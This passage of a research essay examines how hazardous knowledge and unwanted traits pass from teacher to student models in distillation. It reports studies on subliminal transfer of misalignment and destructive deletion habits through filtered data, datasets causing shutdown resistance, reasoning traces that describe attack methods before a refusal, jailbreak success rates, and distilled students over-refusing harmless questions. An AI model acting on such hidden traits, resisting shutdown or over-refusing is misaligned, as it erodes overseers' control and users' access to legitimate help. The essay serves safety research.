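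Their explanation is that a model had written the test documents, which differed from real web pages. In distillation, a classifier that does well on model-written documents might suit a teacher's text better than web text, and one built for the web could do worse on a teacher's text than its results on web text suggest. None of these experiments trained a student on screened text from a teacher. But distillation from sampled text uses the same loss as ordinary pre-training, so removing hazardous text should have a similar effect, provided the classifier works as well on the teacher's text.

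Filtering also has limits that a better classifier wouldn't remove. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models could use the passage to answer it. A student that has never learned a dangerous method could still help somebody who supplies a paper describing it.

*Mark, Don't Erase* adds the objection that a model refuses more precisely when it knows more about the hazardous subject. Rathi and Radford's results support this for document filtering. After they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained on filtered documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. But the model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. They attribute this to the model only having to distinguish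 familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones.

Filtering can also be a base for stronger methods. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) again used medicine as the proxy domain. They trained a model on filtered text and regularly added steps that made it worse at predicting the unwanted text. At a billion parameters, this model took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to reach the level of an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The added steps can still suppress only what the classifier has found.

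### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about how they screen web text and less about how they screen text from a teacher. According to the model card for gpt-oss, two OpenAI models with public weights, the company removed harmful content from the pre-training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Casper and colleagues report that researchers who examined the filtering of gpt-oss found it ineffective. Outsiders can't easily tell why, because model cards often omit how much data a developer removed. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues named several companies that had mentioned filtering for harmful content, and found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

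Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific about text written by models. Beam is a language model with public weights, and one of its two teachers was trained for safe behaviour. For that teacher's training text, Reflection had a model write several answers to each request, along with its reasoning. A second model discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the remaining answers so that the reasoning didn't simply recite the company's policy.

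This procedure checks whether an answer complies with a harmful request, not whether it contains hazardous knowledge. An answer to an innocent question about virology could contain a dangerous detail and still count as correct behaviour. Safety-related samples made up only 1.6% of that teacher's fine-tuning data, and Reflection's account of its safety training describes no similar check on the rest. The company does not report how many answers the second model discarded or how often that model was wrong. Reflection's pre-training filter covered sexual content and personal data, and the company plans to detect individual kinds of harm in the future.

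Without error rates, nobody outside these companies can estimate how many hazardous samples their students trained on.

### What a perfect reader would miss

Even a classifier that never misjudged what a sample says could miss hazards that emerge only when a student combines many samples. The teacher's written reasoning also needs its own screening. Judging a sample's content is also different from judging its effect on the student. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier identifies medical knowledge, whereas the ideal filter would remove whatever makes a model better at medicine, which may include tokens that don't look medical.

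*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, gives an extreme case of traits getting through screening. The researchers told a teacher to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". They removed every sequence that broke a strict format and fine-tuned a student on the rest, and the student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. A misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect also appeared with computer code and mathematical reasoning. Neither AI classifiers nor the researchers, reading the data themselves, could reliably detect the traits. But the effect depended on teacher and student starting from the same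 base model, or from base models that behave alike. Numbers from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student built on GPT-4.1 nano but not one built on Qwen2.5. The researchers also proved that, if the two models start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher.

A small student trained from scratch doesn't meet this condition. The condition is more likely to hold when a company trains several specialists from one base model and merges them by distillation. For instance, Reflection trained Beam's safety teacher from Beam's own pre-trained checkpoint.

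Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested screening on text closer to what companies use. They studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something. This teacher wrote short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and generating reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 keyword patterns, such as words beginning with "delet" or "purg". They trained the students, fresh copies of the original model, on the remaining plans. On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the students' first choice was a destructive action 35.5% of the time on average, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

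They then added an AI auditor, told to reject any plan that hinted at deletion and to reject when unsure. In a small check beforehand, it flagged all five destructive plans that contained no keyword and passed all three harmless ones. It removed 1 of the 1,200 plans in the training data, a plan the keyword filter had missed that called a tool for purging records. Transfer did not fall. The new students averaged 41.8%, an increase that is probably noise, since the three original students ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. Retraining the lowest-scoring student without the removed plan raised its score to 27.8%.

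Part of the effect came from the teacher's short plans rather than a preference for deletion. The plans were much shorter than the original model's, and students that imitated them learned to act at once instead of investigating first. To separate the two causes, Dang and colleagues trained a control teacher on the same tasks, with reversible actions in place of destructive ones. Its students chose a destructive action 6.9% of the time. The gap remained when the agents could investigate freely and their tool calls took effect, with rates of 24.9% for students of the destructive teacher and 4.9% for students of the control.

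The keyword filter may have passed on a signal. It removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans and left some prompts with none. The pattern of gaps could reveal the teacher's tendencies, and an auditor that reads one plan at a time would never notice it. This can't be the whole explanation, because with larger models the filter removed little and the student still picked up the behaviour. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted it.

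Some evidence also suggests that a shared base model isn't always necessary. When Dang and colleagues trained three Qwen students on the Llama teacher's plans, the average rate of destructive choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, although one student's rate fell well below its starting point. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites another experiment from 2026 in which traits passed between model families despite filtering by meaning.

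These experiments measured behaviour: which animal a student prefers, whether it gives misaligned answers, and how readily it deletes things. Neither Cloud and colleagues nor Dang and colleagues tested whether a student could learn a hazardous fact from unrelated text. Facts are probably harder to pass on in this way. A slight change in the weights may be enough to produce a single tendency, such as a liking for owls, whereas a laboratory protocol has many details that all have to be right. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering pre-training data works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not against general tendencies such as toxicity. Cloud and colleagues' theorem applies to any output of the teacher, but it guarantees only that a small training step moves the student in the teacher's direction. A student could take many such steps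 without learning a particular fact, such as what the Velmora caterpillar eats.

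## Can samples that are harmless one by one teach something hazardous together?

A hazard classifier scores each of the teacher's samples separately, but the student learns from the whole set. If s(x) is the score of sample x and τ is the threshold, screening ensures that

s(x) < τ for every sample x in the set

while the developer needs

H(student trained on the set) < h

where H is the student's score on a test of hazardous knowledge and h is the highest score the developer will accept. A set can meet the first condition and fail the second even if the classifier has judged every sample correctly.

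Individually harmless samples can teach something hazardous together in two ways. The steps of a hazardous procedure may be spread across many samples, so the student sees them all even though no sample contains more than one. Or the samples may contain none of the steps but make the student good enough at a related subject to work them out.

### A recipe in twelve documents

Suppose a developer wants to withhold the recipe for Velmora purple, an imaginary dye that comes from the moth's cocoons. The recipe has twelve steps, and the teacher knows them all. Nobody asks the teacher for the recipe, but twelve of its answers to other questions each mention one step. Four of them might look like this:

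| Step | Subject of the answer | Hazard score |
|---|---|---|
| Soak the cocoons in rainwater for nine days | Collecting rainwater | 0.002 |
| Add the ash of fennel stalks | Uses for garden waste | 0.004 |
| Keep the vat no warmer than a hand | The history of thermometers | 0.001 |
| Dry the cloth in the dark | Storing linen | 0.003 |

All of these scores are below 0.0105, the stricter of O'Brien and colleagues' two thresholds. If the teacher had put the twelve steps in one answer, the classifier might have scored it 0.98. A much lower threshold would catch the separate steps, but it would also remove most other text about rainwater, gardens and linen, which scores about the same.

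If the student has a 90% chance of learning each step, independently of the others, it has a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of learning all twelve. At 99% per step, that chance rises to 89%. The student may be more likely to reach the higher rate with a teacher's text than with web text, because a teacher can repeat the same step in many answers and word it differently each time. Researchers rely on this kind of repetition to teach models invented facts. For instance, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) used 30 wordings of each question and answer.

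The student must also connect the steps. This is fairly easy if every document names Velmora purple, but then a keyword filter could find the documents just as easily. If no document names it, the student has twelve apparently unrelated facts, which can be put in 479 million different orders.

### Can models combine what they learned separately?

Out-of-context reasoning means using facts from training that aren't in the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment. In it, a model was trained on text describing an imaginary chatbot that spoke German, and then answered in German when prompted as that chatbot.

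Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could recover a censored fact from hints in other documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance between a place called "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identified the place, but together they implied that it was Paris. Without the statements in its prompt or any written reasoning, the model named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over five hidden cities. In another task, they trained models only on the outcomes of coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers could identify which coin a model had trained on from the probabilities it gave for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

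The models also failed often. Those trained on the inputs and outputs of mathematical functions could often define the simple functions but struggled with more complicated ones, and they were only slightly better than the baseline at composing two functions. When the samples had no shared name such as "City 50337", the models did poorly, though still better than the baseline. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that 2024 models could piece together dangerous knowledge from scattered samples.

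The dye recipe would be harder than the hidden city in several ways. The model had about 5,000 clues for each city, so it could miss many of them, and its training data was about little else. Each step of the recipe is necessary, and the twelve documents might be among 10 million. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, reports a later result that is closer to the case of a few scattered facts. In it, 90 individually harmless biographical details together led a model to identify as Adolf Hitler. Qureshi (2026) writes that this data would have passed "even a very thorough safety audit".

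Balesni and colleagues tested whether models can link just two facts. They trained four models on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", each in a separate document. The models recalled both facts, but when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance. They succeeded when the two facts had appeared in the same document, and often when one was a real fact familiar from pre-training.

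Models trained from scratch show a similar pattern. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on the biographies of 100,000 imaginary people. The models correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts but only 1 to 2% of questions that required combining two. Adding examples of combined facts to the training data raised accuracy on two-fact questions to as much as 76% for people who appeared in those examples, but did not raise it for anyone else. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, likewise found that a standard model answered almost no two-step questions if the linking person or thing was missing from the two-step training examples. One explanation, which *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) draws from earlier work, is that a model may retrieve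 the linking fact correctly in its early layers but fail to use it in later ones.

Large models do much better on real facts. A typical question in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age when he died. Without writing any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of such two-step questions right and 34% of three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

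These tests are too reassuring for a developer worried about misuse, however, because they ban written reasoning. Anyone who has the student can let it reason in writing, and Balesni and colleagues' models answered the same kind of question well when they could work step by step. But a question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse makes clear which facts to look up. "How do you make Velmora purple?" doesn't mention rainwater or fennel ash, so the student must already know that they belong to the recipe. A user who knew the outline could ask about each step separately and combine the answers.

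The student might also combine the wrong facts. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found in five models that the same mechanism produces both correct and false inferences, because a model links ideas that occur together whether or not one causes the other. So a student could add a thirteenth step that spoils the dye. None of these experiments involved a long procedure whose steps had to be complete and in order, so they don't show how often a student could reconstruct one. I expect reconstruction to be rare when each step appears once and without a label, and much more common when the teacher keeps returning to the same subject.

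### When no sample contains a step

A student could also learn about the dye from ordinary textile chemistry, such as how metal salts fix a colour to cloth, why some pigments fade in sunlight, and what ash does to silk. Given a cocoon and a question, it might then work out a recipe nobody had written down. Looking for hidden steps wouldn't help, because there are none. The best-known evidence comes from chemistry. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training open models on harmless-looking outputs of a safeguarded model closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous capability between them and an unrestricted frontier model.

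### Reviewing groups of samples or the whole set

A developer could screen groups of samples instead of single ones by sorting the samples into clusters by subject and having a model judge what somebody could learn from each cluster. Checking every combination is impossible, since 10 million samples form about 50 trillion pairs, and finding the recipe would mean checking groups of twelve. Clustering works only if related steps end up together, and the answers about thermometers and linen probably wouldn't.

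Removing clusters can also discard a lot of harmless text. Suppose seven of the twelve documents land in a cluster of 20,000 about cloth and cleaning. Removing the cluster breaks the recipe but also discards 19,993 harmless documents. A developer who already has the recipe can do better by counting how many documents mention each necessary step and removing all those that mention the rarest one. If that step is the fennel ash, the student loses only a little gardening advice. This method requires a list of hazardous procedures, and it fails if there is a substitute for the ash.

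Reviewers may not recognise how a dataset will change a model's behaviour even when they read all of it. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, gave machine-learning researchers sets of about 150 ordinary-looking samples and asked which of eight behaviours each set would cause, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown. In 63% of trials, the participants chose a behaviour that the set did cause. Random guesses would have been right 50% of the time, because many sets caused several behaviours.

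The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% on the same sets, which suggests AI reviewers would be useful. But it scored that high partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which was true of 67% of the sets. It picked the specific behaviour a set was meant to cause 57% of the time, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% by chance. The reviewers also had a list to choose from, and a real dataset is many thousands of times larger. The study concerned behaviour, so it doesn't show how well reviewers would spot knowledge scattered across samples.

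Treutlein and colleagues' results give another reason for doubt. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the documents in its prompt than after training on them. The researchers didn't let the model reason in writing, which a developer would let a reviewer do, but the comparison shows that a model can learn a pattern through training that it misses when reading.

Another approach is to score each sample by its effect on a model. *DataShield* (2026) does this for harmless-looking fine-tuning data, estimating before training how much each sample would make a model more compliant. Unlike content scores, these estimates could perhaps be added up over a dataset. But a single step of a recipe may have no measurable effect until the student knows the other steps. *DataShield* also describes the screening of pre-training data as underexplored. Removing samples by effect would also deprive the student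 of any harmless knowledge they contain.

### Limiting how much the student learns about a field

Limiting how much of a whole field the training data covers addresses both the steps scattered across samples and the general skill the samples teach together. This is easy in distillation because the developer chooses the prompts, and can cap the number about textile chemistry or allow only school-level questions. The student then never learns enough chemistry to work out how to make the dye, and the teacher has fewer occasions to mention a step.

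But the student also becomes less useful to textile conservators, dye manufacturers and chemistry students. Glarou and Jaggi's medical filter, for example, removed 20% of the tokens in the training data. A narrower limit keeps the student more useful but gives less protection, since much of a field's general skill can be learned from material just outside it.

Limits also don't always last. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models trained without data on certain groups of organisms, with several tiers of exclusion. Reversing the filtering took relatively few resources. Those models work with protein sequences, so the result may not apply to language models, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models resisted fine-tuning for much longer than earlier safeguards had. Still, filtering could remove a good deal of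 useful biology from a model and provide only a modest delay.

### Training a small student first

A developer can test what a dataset teaches, rather than predict it, by training a small trial student on it and running the hazard tests and the relearning test on that student. If the trial student passes, the developer trains the full-sized one on the same text. This sacrifices no useful knowledge unless the trial student fails, but the extra training costs money. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, puts the cost of training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens at roughly $100,000.

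A hazard that appears in a small student is usually worth taking seriously. Ye and colleagues found their datasets by testing them on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 82% of them had the same effect on one with 14 billion. Of the datasets whose effect no AI reviewer had predicted, 53% worked on all five other models, compared with 84% of the predictable ones. Some effects also disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. The search kept only datasets that affected the small model, so these figures don't measure how often a dataset that seems harmless in a small student would be hazardous in a large one.

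Such misses seem likely for combined facts. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring hidden facts in Treutlein and colleagues' tasks, and *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites earlier work in which this kind of inference improved steadily with model size. When Allen-Zhu put two-step puzzles about birth years directly in the prompt, even his 8-billion-parameter models got only about half of them right without written reasoning. Guessing would get a third right, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the models' advantage over guessing. A trial student of this size could fail to assemble the dye recipe even if a much larger student would succeed.

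*Latent Taxonomies* (2026), however, reports that larger models generalised less than smaller ones from the same amount of new data about invented categories, possibly because a small model can't memorise every fact quickly enough and learns the category instead. Developers should therefore test a trial student on each step as well as on the whole recipe. A student that knows eleven of the twelve steps is a concern even if it can't yet put them together.

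The training settings matter too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 ways of preparing training data and found that a small change in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could reverse which of two datasets looked better. With a very low learning rate, the rankings from a 125-million-parameter model had a correlation above 0.95 with those from a fully tuned billion-parameter model. That helps a developer compare the general quality of datasets, but it's less useful for deciding whether one is safe, because a student trained at such a low rate may not learn the recipe at all.

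After an alarm, the developer has to find the samples responsible or throw away far more data than necessary. Leaving out a small part of the data works better than training one student on each half. All twelve documents fall into the same half only once in 2,048 random splits, so usually neither student would know the recipe. But if a student trained on everything except one tenth does not know the recipe, that tenth contains a necessary step, and the developer can repeat the test leaving out only half of that tenth, then a quarter. With 10 million samples, about 20 more runs would isolate a single document, and removing it would lose almost no useful knowledge.

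This assumes that every run gives a clear answer and that the step appears only once. If the teacher has mentioned each step in a hundred answers, removing a tenth of the data still leaves about ninety of those answers. General skill is even harder to trace, because it doesn't depend on any particular document. The developer would have to keep cutting textile chemistry until the trial student passed, and accept whatever the student had lost by then.

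## What do written reasoning traces add to the risk?

Many language models now work through a problem in writing before they answer. This reasoning trace often runs to thousands of tokens, and a student model meant to reason trains on it along with the answer. The trace can contain hazardous details even when the answer is harmless.

### How a student learns to reason from its teacher

*From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The teacher responds to each question several times, each time writing a reasoning trace and an answer. The developer selects or edits these responses and trains the student on them, as in any distillation from sampled text. Training weights trace and answer tokens equally, so the student learns to write the reasoning as well as the answer.

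In January 2025, DeepSeek used this method to distil its reasoning model R1 into six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the training set had about 800,000 samples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, and three-quarters of them were about mathematics or code. For reasoning questions, DeepSeek kept only responses with correct answers and discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The students got no reinforcement learning, but the 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, while a Qwen model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning instead solved 47.0%.

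Developers have since added further training stages. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia fine-tunes a student on written examples, then uses reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation from several specialist teachers. For safety examples, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds a short reasoning trace about why a request may be unsafe and drops any response that a moderation classifier flags. *Ministral 3* describes Mistral's filter for reasoning traces, which removes bad formatting, repetition and unwanted changes of language.

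### Hazardous working before a harmless answer

Suppose a primary school teacher asks the model for a natural dye to use in class. The reasoning trace contains all twelve steps of the recipe for Velmora purple, followed by a note that nine days of soaking is too long and a suggestion to use onion skins instead. The answer explains how to dye cloth with onion skins. A developer who screens only answers will keep this sample, and the student will train on the whole Velmora purple recipe.

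The trace also names the dye and lists the twelve steps in order, so the student no longer has to connect them from twelve documents. Balesni and colleagues' models failed to link two facts from separate documents but succeeded when the facts had appeared together.

A refusal can follow the same kind of reasoning. In an example from *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a user asks R1 how to break into the United Nations' computer networks. The trace describes several attack methods before it mentions that this is illegal, and the answer is a one-sentence refusal. A developer who collects refusals as examples of good behaviour would probably keep this example.

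One cause is that developers have often trained the final answer more strictly than the reasoning. When DeepSeek trained R1's predecessor to solve problems, it rewarded the final answer and its format but didn't constrain the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek later scored R1's traces for harmlessness, but this evidently didn't remove the problem. *HarmThoughts* (2026) describes harm building up within a trace as a model sets aside its first refusal, justifies helping and breaks the task into steps. A classifier that checks one passage at a time may detect nothing serious in the early ones.

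### How traces compare with answers

Zhou and colleagues gave harmful requests to R1, to its 70-billion-parameter student, and to Llama 3.3, the model DeepSeek used to make that student. GPT-4o judged whether each answer or trace contained anything that would help with the request. The table gives the percentage that contained no such help, so higher is safer.

| Test | Llama 3.3, answers | Student, answers | Student, traces | R1, answers | R1, traces |
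|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 40.4 | 51.6 | 48.5 |
| Cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 20.2 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 35.0 | 49.6 | 38.9 |

The traces were less safe than the answers in every test. The gap was wider on a set of jailbreak prompts, where 81% of R1's traces and 67% of its answers were unsafe, so at least one in six of the unsafe traces were followed by a safe answer.

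DeepSeek's own figures also show R1 scoring lower on safety when its reasoning traces are judged along with its answers. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, its score fell from 58.0% to 35.0%. But many of R1's failures on this test involved requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, so the drop may have little to do with dangerous knowledge. Across six safety tests, R1's average fell only from 89.7% to 85.9%.

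*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, in which 15 models each received about 41,000 prompts, mostly from public collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. Two AI judges scored every trace and answer from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles. A case counted as a leak if the trace scored at least 4 on any principle and the answer scored below 4 on all twenty. The leak rate was 0.06% for R1 and 0.84% for its 7-billion-parameter student. Across all 15 models, it ranged from 0.02% to 3.05%.

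These rates are low, but at R1's rate a training set of 800,000 samples would include 480 leaks. Ordinary training questions should cause far fewer leaks than prompts chosen to cause trouble. The principles also cover much more than hazardous knowledge, and misinformation was the most common violation. In up to 1.69% of cases the trace looked safe but the answer did not, so a developer can't screen the traces alone either.

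The most direct evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from unlearning. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied a standard unlearning method to two of R1's students. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on WMDP questions fell from 61.8% to 30.7%, not far above guessing. But an AI judge found that 19.7% of the model's traces still contained relevant facts, correctly ruled out wrong options or pointed to the right one. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figure was 31.2%. A developer who checked only the answers might wrongly conclude that such a model would be a safe teacher.

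### Are students trained on traces less safe?

R1's 70-billion-parameter student gave fewer safe answers than Llama 3.3 in all three tests in the table. Jailbreaks succeeded slightly less often against it, 74.6% of the time compared with 82.1% for Llama. The smaller students are also easy to misuse. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks on the 7-billion-parameter student succeeded 79.75% of the time on HarmBench before any further safety training.

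Hazardous passages in the traces probably explain little of this. R1 had safety training with 106,000 prompts, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek documents no such training for the students. Training on harmless material can also weaken refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes this effect after training on reasoning problems, and *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found it in students distilled on ordinary instructions.

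Distillation can also make a model too cautious. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled students refused 32.0% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. They also produced stereotypes about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%). All these tests measure what a student will write. A student could help with attacks more often without having learned anything new about them, so measuring how much hazardous knowledge leaks through traces would require the matched teachers and relearning tests described earlier.

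### Why long traces are hard to screen

Developers can screen the trace too, but the classifier probably needs training on traces, because *ReasoningShield* (2025) found that existing moderation tools struggle with them. A trace, like any long document, also gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake.

Suppose a developer splits each trace into 40 passages and drops the whole trace if the classifier flags any of them. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless passage with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of losing a harmless trace is

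1 − (1 − f)^40

If the classifier's false-alarm rate per passage, f, is 0.1%, the developer loses 3.9% of harmless traces, or about 31,000 samples in a set the size of DeepSeek's. If f is 0.5%, the developer loses 18%, or about 146,000 samples. To keep the loss to 1%, the classifier could make no more than about one false alarm in 4,000 passages. For comparison, *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a set of 545,416 samples from which the researchers dropped 1.7% for being too long.

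The developer loses a larger share of the traces for difficult problems because those traces are longer. R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. If an average sample of 5,355 tokens contains 40 passages, those lengths correspond to about 52 and 134 passages. At f = 0.5%, the developer would lose 23% of the shorter traces and 49% of the longer ones, which may teach the student most.

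The losses would be even greater in subjects close to the hazard, where most false alarms occur. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of passages about harmless biology, screening would discard 87% of 40-passage traces on that material.

### Drop, cut, rewrite or keep only the answer

A developer can do four things with a flagged trace.

| Treatment | Hazard that can remain | Reasoning ability lost |
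|---|---|---|
| Drop the trace and its answer | Traces in which the classifier misses every hazardous passage | Whole examples, especially long ones |
| Cut the flagged passages | Each passage the classifier misses | Steps on which later steps depend |
| Rewrite the trace | Details that survive the rewrite | Often some, depending on the rewriter |
| Keep only the answer | Hazards in the answer | All practice in step-by-step work on that question |

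Dropping the whole trace is the safest treatment that leaves the other traces intact. If a trace has five hazardous passages and the classifier independently catches 95% of such passages, it will almost certainly catch at least one, and the developer will drop the trace. Cutting only the flagged passages would leave at least one hazardous passage in 23% of such traces. Real errors are less independent than this example assumes, since a classifier that misses one description of a step may miss the next. *ThinkSafe* (2026) takes the stricter approach of keeping only traces that a safety classifier judges safe.

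Cutting a passage from a trace preserves more examples but leaves a gap in the argument. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that a student can reproduce a step reliably only if it can produce the steps before it. After a cut, the student may learn to reach a conclusion without the working that justified it. Loss masking has a similar drawback because it leaves the passage in as context, which the student won't have when it reasons by itself.

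Another model can close the gap by rewriting the trace. In the dye example, it could replace the recipe with "Velmora purple takes too long" and keep the rest. But that model has to recognise the hazard, and the student may learn less from the new version. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites evidence that traces written with the correct answer in view can make worse training material, even though the answer is right.

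*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) tested a small student model trained for computer-security tasks on full, shortened or no reasoning traces. The student succeeded in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of test runs with full traces, about three-fifths with shortened ones, and a little over half with none. The rewrite was meant to shorten the traces, so one that removed only hazardous details might lower the success rate less.

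Keeping the answer and discarding the trace removes any hazardous content found only in the trace, but the student gets no example of how to reach the answer. It may also become less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that students trained on a reasoning model's refusals without its reasoning were less safe than before. The researchers suggest that the students copied the wording of the refusals without learning why the requests were harmful.

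A developer could remove the reasoning traces for science questions, keep only the answers, and still have nearly all the other traces, since science questions made up only 1.3% of DeepSeek's samples. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning learned in one subject can help in another. When they suppressed traces on hazardous topics without protecting general reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on two mathematics tests and a science test fell to zero. When they added mathematical traces to preserve its reasoning, its science score was 40.4%, slightly above the original 38.9%. However, this model already knew how to reason, and a new student might still need some scientific traces to learn scientific reasoning.

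### A test with rare diseases

An experiment from October 2026 shows how well cutting can work on a harmless pattern. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) gave a teacher 18,388 patient descriptions with the correct diagnoses and had it write traces connecting the two. The traces often revealed that the teacher had seen the diagnosis, in sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". A student with 1.5 billion parameters learned to write similar sentences. Given only the descriptions in 2,000 test cases, it wrote such a phrase 33.9% of the time, and 89.1% of those phrases named the wrong disease.

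The researchers trained a second student on the same traces after deleting the phrases with a text-matching rule. This student produced them in only 3 of the 2,000 cases. It diagnosed 19.6% of cases correctly, compared with 17.2% for the first student and 15.5% for the teacher.

The gain was limited partly because the rule deleted every such phrase, including useful ones. In the 604 test cases where the first student's phrase named the wrong disease, the filtered student got 10.6% correct and the first student got 2.7%. In the 74 cases where the phrase named the right disease, the filtered student got 50% correct and the first student got 77%. Those 74 cases may just have been easier, since the researchers grouped them by the first student's output. The researchers also trained only one student of each kind, and their count misses any wording the rule doesn't cover.

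Deleting the phrase also reduced self-correction. The first student corrected itself 0.83 times per response on average and the filtered student 0.15 times, perhaps because the phrase had often led to a correction.

This was also easier than removing hazardous knowledge, because the phrase had a nearly fixed form, while a teacher can describe a dangerous step in many different ways. The rule left the diagnosis in the answer, so the student could still learn which symptoms belong to which disease. The student's accuracy was 13% on the diseases with the fewest training cases and 30% on those with the most. To keep that knowledge from the student, Singh and colleagues would have had to remove the diagnoses and probably many of the symptoms.

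### Traits in filtered traces

Cloud and colleagues found that some traits can pass to a student through mathematical reasoning traces even after filtering. Habits of reasoning can also pass between model families. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) trained a Llama student on traces from a Qwen-based teacher, then measured which sentences received the most attention inside each model. The two models' attention patterns were more similar after training. The traces were unfiltered and the habit was harmless, but the result suggests that a student learns which steps matter as well as what they contain, and hazard classifiers aren't built to detect that.

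In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained models on their own responses to 20 harmful prompts. They added instructions that, when placed in a prompt, did not make the original model more likely to comply with harmful requests and sometimes made it less likely. The models still became more compliant over successive rounds of training.

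## How can probabilities and hidden states carry what the text leaves out?

A token with a low probability rarely appears in a teacher's text. If the teacher gives it the probability p in some context, the chance that it appears at least once in n samples from that context is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the teacher gives a token probability p = 0.001, the token has a one-half chance of appearing at least once in n = 693 samples. A single appearance gives only a rough estimate of p. The standard error of an estimate from n samples, as a fraction of p, is √((1 − p) / (pn)), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100,000 samples. With logits, the student gets the exact probability after the teacher processes the context once.

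| Token's probability | Samples for an even chance of seeing it | Samples for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 25.9% ("fennel" in the moth example) | 3 | 290 |
| 1.3% ("clover") | 54 | 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 100,000 |
| 0.0001% | 693,000 | 100 million |

These samples must all come from the same context, but a long context rarely occurs twice in a training set. A student partly makes up for this by combining what it learns from similar contexts, such as "Velmora caterpillars eat" and "Velmora larvae feed on".

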